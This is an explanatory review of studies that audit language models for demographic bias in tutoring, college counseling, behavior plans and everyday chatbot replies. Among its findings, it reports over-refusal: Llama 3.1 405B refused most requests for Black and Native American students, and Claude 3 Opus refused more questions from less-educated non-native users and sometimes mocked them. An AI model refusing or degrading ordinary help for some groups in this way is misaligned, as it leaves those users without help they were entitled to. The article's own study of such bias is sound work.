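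The two tasks often gave opposite results. When choosing among news articles, GPT-4o gave female students easier versions than male students, and disabled students harder versions than students without disabilities. When writing explanations, it gave disabled students simpler text, and its results for gender were mixed. Gemini and Llama wrote more complex explanations for female students than for male students.

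The writing task is probably the more reliable of the two. The reading level of the explanations rose as expected, from about grade 7 for a child to grade 10 for a teenager, 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert. In the choosing task, many models gave "expert" students easier texts than expected, which suggests that their choices weren't a reliable measure of how they rated a student's ability.

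Weissburg and colleagues report that bias was lowest for race and gender and highest for income and disability. Their formula makes this ranking hard to interpret. It takes each group's average grade level, subtracts the average for all groups in the same category, and divides by the standard deviation within that category. Two groups that get explanations at grade levels 10.0 and 10.2 would score −1 and +1, and so would two groups at grade levels 8 and 12. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, a trivial gap and a serious one would get the same bias score. Reporting the gap in grade levels would be more useful to a teacher.

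*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) used the same tasks and scores to test four models with profiles of American and Indian students, and found that income produced the most widespread bias. The same problem with the formula affects its comparisons between categories.

The clearest racial difference in the older study is in how often one model refused to answer. When asked to choose an explanation, Llama 3.1 405B refused more than 90% of the time for students labeled "black" or "native american," but less than 20% of the time for every other label. The researchers removed these refusals before calculating bias, so the bias scores don't reflect them. A student who gets no explanation is worse off than one who gets an explanation that is a little too easy, even if the refusal was meant to prevent stereotyping.

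The written explanations also contained stereotypes. GPT-4o used apples and oranges to explain exchange rates to a low-income student, and international investments to explain them to a high-income student. All the models often replied in Spanish to a "hispanic" student, although the prompt was in English.

Contrary to expectation, there was no sign that models stereotype students more in one subject than another. The patterns were similar across seven news topics and in math problems.

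### A commercial tutor

Most audits give a general-purpose model a short instruction to act as a tutor. A commercial product adds its own instructions, lesson materials and filters, any of which could change the result. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested one such product, LiveHint AI, a math tutor that Carnegie Learning had launched only in school districts that approved it.

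Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering described the work in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The researchers ran LiveHint AI on different language models and sent it messages from simulated students. They varied each message by adding a statement such as "I am Spanish," switching from American to Indian English, or adding slang and typing errors. As in normal use, the cues appeared in the student's messages rather than in the tutor's instructions.

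Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since replaced, was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish when a student mentioned being Spanish. It also tended to add explanations and use simpler language when a message contained slang or typos. The director's account gives no results for race or gender, and no figures for how often the replies changed or by how much.

Simpler language may help a student whose errors come from limited English. But a student who understands the math and types carelessly may also get easier explanations than a classmate with the same question. An audit would need to vary the quality of the student's mathematical reasoning as well as the spelling to tell these cases apart.

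## College advice, course placement and behaviour plans

Students can check a tutor's hint by trying to solve the problem, but advice about which college to aim for or whether to take an honors course is harder to check, and they may live with the result for years. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six language models 243,000 multiple-choice questions about imaginary American students to see whether this kind of advice depends on a student's identity.

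### A counselor who answers with one letter

The researchers told each model that it was a school counselor with 15 years of experience, then gave it a short description of a student and a question with four options. The model had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. One of the shortest descriptions was "A student is being evaluated for college recommendations." One question about such a student was what to recommend after high school, with options ranging from going straight to work (1 point) to a good university (4 points).

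The 900 descriptions cover ten kinds of decision, including college advice, course placement, gifted programs and discipline. Each kind has nine levels of detail, with ten descriptions at each level. The shortest descriptions contain only the label. Others add vague praise or criticism, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged." The most detailed give a grade point average (GPA, out of 4), an attendance rate and a disciplinary record. In some of these, the teachers' opinion contradicts the record. For example, teachers call one student with a GPA of 3.6 unmotivated.

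The control version used only the word "student," and the other 14 added a label. Eight combined a race (African American, Hispanic, Asian or White) with a gender, four gave the family's class, from low-income to affluent, and two described the student as first-generation or as coming from an immigrant family. No label combined race with income, so the study doesn't test whether the models treat a poor Black student differently from a rich one.

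The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner (both version 3.2), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5. Each received every prompt once. To see how much answers varied between runs, the researchers sent the shortest descriptions to DeepSeek Chat five times. Its answers were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.89 between runs, but the researchers didn't check the other five models.

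### Differences by income and race

Adamczyk and colleagues subtracted the control's average score from each label's average. Each comparison used 180 answers under a label (from ten descriptions, three questions and six models) and 180 for the control. Of the 756 comparisons, 111 (15%) were statistically significant after correction. The correction aims to limit false positives to about one in 20 significant results, so perhaps five or six of the 111 are due to chance.

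The 756 comparisons cover only six of the ten kinds of decision. In the other four, which include discipline, a student's three answers did not agree well enough to average, so the researchers analyzed those questions separately.

The table gives some of the larger differences. Most come from the descriptions that contain only a label.

| Label | Decision | Difference from control (points) |
|---|---|---|
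| Low-income | Graduation planning | −0.59 |
| Low-income | College advice | −0.42 |
| Affluent | Graduation planning | +0.39 |
| Affluent | College advice | +0.47 |
| Black girls | College advice | +0.37 |
| Asian girls | College advice | +0.36 |
| Asian girls | Meeting with parents | +0.51 |
| Asian boys | Meeting with parents | +0.46 |
| Hispanic boys | Extracurricular activities | −0.36 |
| Hispanic boys | Gifted programs | −0.28 |
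| Immigrant family | Gifted programs | −0.34 |

A difference of 0.37 is equivalent to 37 answers in every 100 moving up by one option. The college advice score averages the answers to three questions, about the recommended path, the student's potential and their likely career, so the figure for Black girls doesn't mean that the models recommended a better college for 37 in 100 of them.

Family income affected the models' ratings more than race did. When the models were given only a label, the average size of the difference was 0.31 points for class labels and 0.15 for racial labels. In graduation planning, they rated affluent students almost one point above low-income students, where the largest possible gap was three points. Human teachers also tend to expect less of poorer students.

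Results by race varied with the type of decision. Asian students did well throughout, Black girls did well in college advice, and Hispanic boys did badly in two areas. These figures compare each group with "a student," not with a White student, so +0.37 for Black girls doesn't mean they scored above White girls. The same issue arises in the Stanford study of essay feedback, where even the White label changed the comments.

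Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that some historically disadvantaged groups did better than the control because companies overcorrected during training. A model trained hard enough not to underrate Black students, for example, may end up overrating them. But another of their results makes this kind of explanation less convincing.

When a description was vaguely critical, all the racial groups scored above the control, including White students. In graduation planning, the differences reached +0.62 for Asian girls and +0.50 for Black girls. Overcorrection for past discrimination wouldn't raise White students' scores. A simpler possibility is that any detail about who a student is makes a model less likely to dismiss that student.

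The models also differed a lot. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, and its average differed significantly from the control for only one of the 14 labels, working-class. Grok had the widest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner rated every racial group, including White students, above the control. Such averages can hide effects in opposite directions. DeepSeek Chat's average for low-income students was only −0.03, probably because higher scores after vague criticism offset lower scores elsewhere. GPT-5.2's average is less likely to hide such effects because its differences were small at each level of detail.

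### Vague descriptions and school records

The main finding is that labels changed the model's answers less when the prompt gave concrete information about the student. The average size of the difference between a label and the control was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete records. It fell most for class labels, from 0.31 with only a label to 0.08 with an average record, while for racial labels it fell from 0.15 to 0.06. As with the tutoring averages, chance alone would keep these above zero, so some of the remaining 0.07 is probably noise.

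Adamczyk and colleagues think that models use group associations to fill in missing information about a student. This is plausible because models are trained to predict text, and that text includes a great deal about which kinds of students go to which kinds of college. If a prompt describes a student only as affluent, the model has no other information about that student to base its answer on.

An invented example shows how a record would shrink the gap. Suppose a model's training leads it to expect a score of 2.4 for low-income students and 3.4 for affluent ones. With no other information, those are its answers, and the gap is one point. Now add a record that points to a score of 2.8, and suppose the model gives the record 80% of the weight and the group expectation 20%:

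low-income: 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 2.72

affluent: 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 2.92

The gap falls to 0.2 points, although the model's associations with the two groups haven't changed. If this is what happens, the gap could widen again whenever the record contains little information.

This account fits the income results well, but it predicts that a record will shrink a gap, not reverse it, and on one question the gap reversed. That question asked whether a student's difficulties were due to lack of effort or to outside circumstances. After vague praise, the models attributed the difficulties of immigrant and working-class students more to lack of effort than they did the control's (−0.25 and −0.23). With an average record, they attributed both groups' difficulties more to outside circumstances than the control's, by slightly larger margins (+0.30 and +0.29). DeepSeek Reasoner is another exception,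 since labels still raised its scores by a mean of 0.29 points when the record was average.

The design may also exaggerate the benefit of records. A student with a GPA of 3.8 and excellent attendance will get the top option under almost any label, so the labels can't make much difference. The average records avoid that problem, but the example, which includes a GPA of 2.8, also mentions that teachers describe the student as average. That description nearly answers one of the questions, which is how much potential the student has, from below average to exceptional. Repeating the test with grades and attendance but without the teachers' opinion would be useful.

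### What one letter leaves out

The single-letter format makes scoring easy, because nobody has to interpret the reply. It also removes most of what a counselor does. Asked to advise someone about whom it knows one fact, a chatbot in ordinary use might ask for grades and interests first. Here it had to guess, so the largest differences come from a situation that a sensible tool would avoid. (Some tools may not be sensible, of course.)

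Multiple-choice answers can also miss small differences in how a model responds to students. A model may answer "average" for two students even if it assigns that answer a much higher probability for one than for the other. In a written reply, the difference might appear as a warmer tone or an extra suggestion. Researchers could detect differences too small to change the answer by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the four letters, where companies make these available.

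Most importantly, the "good university" option doesn't specify a university, so a model could choose it for every student and still send some of them to less selective places. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) summarizes tests from 2024 in which Claude recommended colleges with lower admission test scores and lower graduate salaries to Black students. The favorable score for Black girls therefore doesn't rule out worse advice in practice, though those tests used an old Claude model.

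### Majors and careers

In audits of advice about what to study, the model can name specific subjects. These audits go back at least to *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (2023), which found that ChatGPT recommended different sets of majors to students who differed in race, gender or income. The results on race are limited and mostly old. In the 2024 tests summarized in the Maryland paper, ChatGPT recommended science and engineering majors more often to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with identical academic profiles.

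There is more evidence on gender. The best audit of degree choices is probably *Beyond Names*, the study of grammatical gender, because its cue is so slight. It asked in Italian for five degree courses to consider, and changed only the endings of words such as *studente* and *studentessa* (a male and a female student). In one pair of replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested computer engineering and economics to both students. It also suggested medicine, communication and biotechnology to the male student, and nursing, language mediation and psychology to the female student.

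The researchers scored each list from 0 to 15 for how much science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) it contained. A STEM course in first place earned 5 points, one in second place earned 4, and so on down to 1 for fifth place, so a list with STEM courses in first and third place scored 8. They then calculated how far the scores for one gender would have to move, on average, to match the scores for the other.

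Across the 11 models tested, the distance between masculine and feminine prompts was 1.20 points. About 7% of the lists for feminine prompts scored 0 or 1, meaning they had almost no STEM, while lists for the other prompts rarely scored below 4. Adding typical Italian first names increased the distance to 1.73 points.

However, the average of 1.20 combines three ways of asking, and they gave very different results:

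| Wording | Distance between masculine and feminine (points out of 15) |
|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 |
| "My son" or "my daughter" | 0.57 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 |

Students and parents ask in the first two ways, while telling a model "You are a student" sets up a role-play. The relevant figure for a real student is therefore about half a point, equivalent to moving one STEM course down one place in every second list. This difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than the headline figure and may be partly noise, since masculine and gender-neutral prompts were 0.20 points apart in the first-person version.

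The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones weren't reliably less biased. Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by one measure GPT-3.5 was among the least biased. Like the shortest descriptions in the counseling study, the prompts contained nothing about the student's grades or interests. The researchers plan to test whether a stated interest outweighs the effect of gender.

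*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers asked the models to recommend master's programs for 360 imaginary students who varied by gender, nationality and wealth. The models steered women towards social sciences and men towards engineering and computer science, and they often suggested gender studies or social work to transgender students. They also recommended more prestigious universities to richer students.

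The strongest recent evidence on careers concerns working adults. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested the advice AI models give on negotiating a job offer. In its preregistered main experiment, four models answered 80,000 prompts that differed only in the candidate's name and pronouns. Every model recommended a higher salary target for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the narrowest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

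The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate for. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. The odds that remote work ranked higher were 2.3 times as great for a woman. When 500 American adults rated how strongly each item suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver, their ratings closely matched the gaps between the models' rankings for men and women. All the names were typically White, so the experiment didn't test for differences by race.

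The candidates had not expressed any preference, and Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to them is discrimination, even if women do value flexible work more on average. I think most counselors would agree in the case of a student, because students ask for advice to find out what suits them, not what people like them usually do.

A detailed description may reduce the gender gap here too. Hossain and colleagues also had their neutral assistant write the career plans on its own, and it recommended typically male jobs for 67.5% of the men and the same share of the women. The assistant's instructions to consider only skills and experience may have mattered as much as the detail in the biographies, since the experiment did not separate the two.

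### Behavior plans

Teachers also ask AI tools how to handle a student who misbehaves. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, published an assessment of four AI "teacher assistants," chatbots adapted for lesson planning and paperwork. Two of them, MagicSchool and Google's Gemini in Google Classroom, each had a tool specifically for behavior plans.

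Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes a test that used one prompt about a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. The testers ran the prompt 50 times with names associated with White students and 50 times with names associated with Black students, half of them male and half female.

Common Sense Media concluded that the plans for Black-sounding names were more punitive and those for White-sounding names more supportive. For Annie, Gemini recommended calm, consistent responses to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses, with reinforcement for "desired behaviors." For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations and teaching replacement behaviors, but it didn't mention positive reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

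These examples show less help more clearly than they show harsher punishment. An immediate response to aggression isn't necessarily punitive, and the main fault of Kareem's plan is how little it contains. Coffey (2025), in *More Schools Are Considering Education-Focused AI Tools*, likewise reports that replies for Black-sounding names were shorter and less helpful. The press coverage relies on quoted phrases and gives no count of punitive or supportive plans, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

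Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, at first thought the plans for Black-sounding names were "pretty good," he told Prothero (2025) for *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* He saw the pattern only when he compared all of them with all the plans for White-sounding names.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of the 50 plans for White-sounding names include positive reinforcement, but only 30 of the 50 for Black-sounding names do. A teacher who gets a plan without it has no reason to suspect bias, because ten of the plans for White-sounding names lack it too. Even someone with all 100 plans would find that this large gap only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Born and colleagues point out that job candidates are in the same position as the teacher, because an employer can compare what it offers men and women, but a candidate never sees the advice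 that someone else got.

Google and MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that they could not replicate the findings, but Google turned off the shortcut that prompted teachers to generate behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool, whose website had promoted the tool as "unbiased," said it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names. It also said it was working with Common Sense Media to detect bias better.

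The difference could be real despite the failed replications. If the true rates in the example were 80% and 60%, a second test of the same size would miss the gap about four times in ten. Knowing how many plans the companies generated and how they compared them would help. But a difference found in one set of 100 plans for one imaginary student could partly reflect chance or the particular names.

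The result also seems to conflict with the counseling study, where Black students described in vaguely critical terms scored above the control. The two tests differ in almost every respect, including the models, the task and the form of the answer, but the racial cue may matter most. Adamczyk and colleagues stated the student's race, while the behavior test only implied it through a name. An earlier audit, summarized in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, also used names and found that models gave the least favorable advice about Black women. A model might have learned to be careful when a prompt states race but not when a name implies it, as Warr and colleagues suspected of GPT-3.5. Running the same behavior prompt with both kinds of cue would test this.

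Common Sense Media's objection to these tools goes beyond race. Its *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI for behavior plans or for the individualized education programs that US schools write for students with disabilities. Such documents should draw on many sources over a long period, but the tools work from a few sentences. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) found that the school version of Gemini would still draft notices removing a student from school without the facts needed to justify them.

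## Everyday chatbot replies when only the user's name changes

Many students ask an ordinary chatbot, rather than a tutoring product, to explain photosynthesis or suggest a story topic, often from an account that stores their first name. The largest study of how a name affects such chats comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) summarizes the study, which compared replies across millions of real requests. The requests covered 66 tasks in nine domains, including education. The six models studied, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, all date from October 2024 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced them in ChatGPT.

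Research on fairness in AI has mostly dealt with decisions about other people, such as which applicants a company should interview. OpenAI calls this third-person fairness. Its study is about first-person fairness, or how a chatbot treats the person using it.

### How the comparison worked

ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations unless the user turns the memory feature off. The researchers imitated this by giving a model the same request with different stored names, then compared the replies. They used common American names that suggested a man or a woman and one of four racial or ethnic groups (Black, Asian, Hispanic or White).

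To protect users' privacy, the researchers didn't read the chats. They had GPT-4o compare the replies and report only overall patterns. They measured the quality of the answers, including their accuracy and how often they contained made-up facts. They also measured how often the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype. Finally, GPT-4o looked for recurring differences and described them in words, an open-ended search like the Stanford study's word counts.

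OpenAI found no difference in quality between groups. This is reassuring for a student who wants a correct answer, but it is weak evidence of how well the answer teaches. Two explanations of photosynthesis can both be correct even if one leaves out all the chemistry. GPT-4o detected occasional differences in tone, level of detail and complexity of language in every type of task.

### Subtracting the reversed stereotypes

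Harmful stereotypes are hard to count because a chatbot's replies vary from run to run. Suppose Emily and John both ask for a weekend project, and the model suggests baking bread to Emily and building a radio to John. The difference may reflect a stereotype, or the replies might differ only by chance, as they could if neither user gave a name. If it is chance, Emily will get the radio and John the bread just as often. The researchers therefore subtracted the number of reversed pairs from the number of stereotyped ones.

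As an invented example, take 10,000 pairs of replies, of which 60 follow a stereotype and 52 reverse it:

net rate = (60 − 52) / 10,000 = 0.08%

Without the subtraction, the rate would be 0.6%, more than seven times as high, and most of it would be unrelated to names.

Even the remaining eight pairs could be due to chance. If a coin flip decided the direction of each of the 112 pairs, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √112, or about 10.6, so a gap of eight would not be unusual. With a million pairs and the same rates, the gap would be 800 and the standard deviation about 106, which practically rules out chance. An effect this small can be detected only in a very large sample, and few organizations apart from the chatbot companies have one.

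The subtraction also removes some of the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o wasn't told which reply had gone to which name, so its false alarms should add equally to both counts and cancel. The subtraction doesn't correct for stereotypes that GPT-4o misses. If it missed half of the pairs in the example, the counts would be 30 and 26, and the net rate would drop to 0.04%.

Combining results can also cancel out real effects. A model might steer girls towards nursing when they ask about careers, yet give them more stories with engineers as heroines. Both patterns are responses to the user's name, but added together they could come out near zero. OpenAI also calculated separate results for each task, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model can lean in opposite directions on two requests of the same type.

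### Stories and an ambiguous abbreviation

The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across all pairs of replies. OpenAI also reported that less than 1% of the pairs in which the name made a difference reflected a harmful stereotype.

A student who sends 20 requests on each of 180 school days sends 3,600 a year. At 0.1%, the first figure above, the student's name would shift three or four of the replies towards a harmful stereotype.

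The rate varied widely by task and model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most biased of the six models, had a net rate above 2% when it wrote stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Story writing was the worst task overall, and OpenAI found more stereotypes in long, open-ended replies than in short ones. That makes sense, because a model has few choices to make when it balances a chemical equation, but when it writes a story it has to invent the characters, their jobs and what they want. Bias should therefore be rarer when a student asks a chatbot to check algebra than when they ask for a short story or project ideas.

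Some of the differences in stories are not clearly harmful. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got female main characters. A girl might enjoy a story about someone like her, but a teacher who wants the class to write about people unlike themselves might be less pleased.

In one example OpenAI published, a user asked an older version of ChatGPT for five simple projects for "ECE." The model suggested projects in early childhood education when the user had a female name and in electrical and computer engineering when the user had a male name. OpenAI cautioned that its examples were not typical. "ECE" can mean either field, and most people who work with young children are women, so guessing from the name may be right more often than a random guess. But a woman studying engineering would get projects for the wrong field, and the model could have asked which one she meant.

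A student who saw an obvious mistake in a reply would rephrase her question at once, but nobody would correct a list of essay topics that leans slightly towards family life for girls and technology for boys, because it contains no visible mistake.

Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after post-training than before. On a task where 0.6% of pairs were stereotyped on balance, a reduction of that size would leave between 0.05% and 0.2%. The tutoring study found a much less clear benefit from extra training in how to teach, but the two kinds of training reward different things.

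The reduction may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Post-training teaches a model to write replies that get good ratings, and the judge, GPT-4o, had also gone through OpenAI's post-training. If the people who rated replies for OpenAI tended to overlook some kind of stereotype, the chatbot might keep producing it and the judge might keep missing it. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check with a judge from another company.

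### Weaker evidence on race

OpenAI checked GPT-4o's ratings by having people rate the same publicly available chats. The human ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial and ethnic ones.

This matters because GPT-4o also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender. The chatbots may have produced fewer, but a judge that is worse at recognizing racial stereotypes would report fewer even if the chatbots produced just as many. Some of the disagreement may also come from the people, who can differ over what counts as a racial stereotype. OpenAI said that both the definition and the judge need more work. The result for gender is therefore fairly solid, but finding few racial stereotypes is not good evidence that the chatbots produced few.

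The headline rate of 0.1% also calls for caution when applied to schoolwork, because it probably wouldn't include the kind of racial pattern that worried the Stanford researchers. A judge looking for *harmful* stereotypes has little reason to object to praise in one reply or a request for stronger evidence in another, even if they follow that pattern. The search for recurring differences could still reveal such a pattern.

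Outsiders can't check that rate because it is based on private chats. OpenAI published the instructions it used to pass names to the models, so other researchers can run the same experiment on public chats or on requests they write themselves, but the resulting rate would apply only to the requests they tested. Stories produce many more stereotypes than most other tasks, so an average over real use depends heavily on how many users ask for stories, which only OpenAI knows.

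*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes a partial solution. Companies that provide models would study how their development decisions affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to do this work. Companies that build products with these models would disclose information about their users and about personalization, and run their own rigorous tests. For a school chatbot, the disclosures could include whether the product passes the student's name to the model.

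OpenAI acknowledges other limits. The study focused on English and on names that suggest one of two genders, and many users never share their name. Other details in a chat probably affect replies too, and tests with different cues don't always give the same results as tests that use names.

### Name tests of newer models

OpenAI said in 2024 that the method had become part of its standard tests, but its system cards, the reports it publishes on individual models, have included it less regularly. The fairness section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers only BBQ, a set of questions about people in short scenarios. One might describe a boy and a girl who took a math test and ask which one failed. If the scenario doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the girl is relying on a stereotype. BBQ can detect prejudice about third parties, but it doesn't give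 the user a name, so it can't show whether girls and boys get different help.

The 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports name results. In this version of the test, the user gives a name such as Ashley or Brian, the model says hello, and the user then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o still judges the replies. OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts because GPT-4o mini often gave biased replies to them. It describes these prompts as about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use.

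| Model | Published score (lower is better) | Score before dividing by ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 | 0.0997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 | 0.088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 | 0.112 |

OpenAI describes the published score as the expected difference in biased answers between male and female names. If the score is a proportion, as this description suggests, GPT-5.5's is about 1.1%, more than ten times the overall rate in the 2024 study. But the tests differ too much to conclude that ChatGPT has become ten times as biased. The newer test uses prompts chosen for being difficult, and dividing by ten adjusts for this only roughly, since these prompts may differ from ordinary ones by much more than a factor of ten. It also has the user state a name at the start of the chat and the model repeat it, which makes the name more prominent than a line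 in a stored memory.

Comparing the four models is more useful, and it shows no clear progress. GPT-5.5's score is 27% higher than GPT-5.4's, but OpenAI reports that the difference is within the margin of error. That is expected, because a test of this size can detect only large changes in bias. If each of the 600 prompts counts once, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of at least two percentage points in either direction, and the two models are 2.4 points apart before the division.

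The test can also miss new stereotyping because its prompts were chosen for an old model's poor results. A newer model may have stopped stereotyping on those prompts and started on others, perhaps in longer conversations or in tasks that few people gave a chatbot in 2024. A fixed set of prompts makes scores comparable over time, but the prompts gradually become less like what students ask. The system card also gives no results by race, although the 2024 study tested names from four racial and ethnic groups.

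OpenAI repeated the test for its GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026, again only for gender, and published the scores as a chart.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to respond more cautiously when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Few people would object to deliberately treating teenagers differently in this way. The company then tests replies to teenagers in six areas of risk, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These areas all concern safety, so good scores in them don't show that boys and girls get equally good help with homework.

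All the name scores above are for OpenAI's models, so they don't show how Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini would score. Models from different companies can vary widely on the same task, as they did in the salary negotiation study by Born and colleagues. A school choosing between chatbots would need scores for each one, produced with the same prompts, names and judge.

### When the student's writing is the cue

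Even when students leave out their names, how they write and what they say about themselves can reveal their education and fluency. These cues have produced larger differences in accuracy than names did in OpenAI's study.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. Some questions covered school-level science, and the others tested common misconceptions. Every question had a correct answer, so it was clear whether a different reply was also a worse one.

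The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and least accurate when it described someone with both. Claude 3 Opus also refused about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some replies were condescending or mocked the way the user spoke.

These failures are serious for anyone using a chatbot to study, because the students who most need a correct explanation were the least likely to get one. However, all three models are old, and a biography is a much stronger cue than a name. Few students tell a chatbot that their English is poor, although its memory might well store the fact that a user is learning the language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that they did not measure the effects on actual users. The study also didn't vary race or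 gender, so it bears on race only indirectly, through groups in which more students are still learning English.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal tested whether signs of a user's identity in the writing itself changed models' answers to questions about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries. Race, gender and age all affected the answers. For example, the models gave different medical advice to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms.

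The models suggested lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, but higher salaries for women than for men. Born and colleagues found the opposite gender gap. The two studies used different models and questions, so each result could be right for its own setting. Neither supports a general claim that chatbots undervalue or overvalue women.

None of the five topics is a school subject, but the political questions are similar to civics homework. The models were more likely to shift factual answers in a conservative direction for older users and in a liberal direction for younger ones.

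Style is hard to isolate in this kind of research. People from different groups write about different topics as well as in different styles, so a model may be responding to the topic rather than the wording. A stricter method is to rewrite one message in several styles while keeping the facts fixed, as Jadhav and colleagues did with a small set of test answers.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) applies this method on a much larger scale to consumer complaints to a US financial regulator. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles representing combinations of age, education, social class and type of place (urban, suburban or rural), with instructions to preserve every fact. Each model then judged its own rewrites. The researchers first explored 2,000 complaints (144,000 rewrites), then finalized their analysis and ran it once on 1,000 new complaints. This guards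 against the kind of circularity that affected the Stanford word lists.

The design also has weaknesses. Each GPT model judged only its own rewrites, so a difference between models could come from the judging or from the writing. A language model's idea of how a poor or rural person writes may also be a stereotype, in which case the experiment would measure how one model responds to a stereotype written by another. Anyone adapting the design for schools could avoid relying on these stereotypes by having students with different backgrounds rewrite the same homework question in their own words, then checking each chatbot answer for accuracy and difficulty.

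## Why audits reach different answers

Some results so far contradict each other, such as those on whether models suggest higher salaries for women or for men. Differences between models explain some of these conflicts. But audits of the same model can also reach different results, because they signal identity in different ways, use different kinds of questions or analyze the answers differently.

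### The cue

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether it matters how a prompt signals identity. They combined 14,440 questions about health, pay and legal rights with four kinds of cue: names, dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements. They gave the resulting 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B (a fully open model) and GPT-5.2. The models had to answer with yes, no or a number.

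For each question, the researchers calculated how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without a cue. They also checked whether two cues for the same group moved the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 means the two cues had matching effects, and 0 means their effects were unrelated.

| Cues for the same group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
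| Conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and direct statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The type of cue affected answers more than the user's demographic group did. Answers to Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but answers to users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the types differed. In a smaller check, GPT-5.2 answered yes to between 72% and 92% of health questions, depending on which cue, if any, the prompt contained. Repeat runs changed these percentages by only about one percentage point.

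When a name signaled the user's race, the average answers for Black and White users were almost the same, which fits the small and inconsistent effects of names in the Stanford study. One possible reason is that models often don't link a name to a race. When the researchers asked Llama to guess each user's race, it identified users with Black names as Black only 5% to 11% of the time, depending on the list of names. GPT-5.2 did so 9% to 36% of the time, and OLMo2 never did. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 were right more than 99% of the time.

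However, a cue can change an answer even if the model doesn't predict the user's race from it. OLMo2 never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models. The wording itself may have caused the change. Earlier conversations also add much more than information about race. They raised the reading level of the prompt by about five school grades, and in one example the Black user had asked about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

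Tonneau and colleagues examined how often the choice of cue would change an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and advice type they studied, at least two cues produced opposite results for which race did better. The direction found with a single cue differed from the one found with most cues in the same combination in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

They describe this as how often a single-cue audit would get the direction wrong, but the majority of cues isn't necessarily right. Three of the cues were lists of names that gave nearly identical results, so names had extra weight in the majority. Many of the gaps were also tiny. One gender reversal was in GPT-5.2's health advice, where women got a yes between 1.5% less often and 0.1% more often than men, depending on the cue. The largest racial gap for any cue was 8%.

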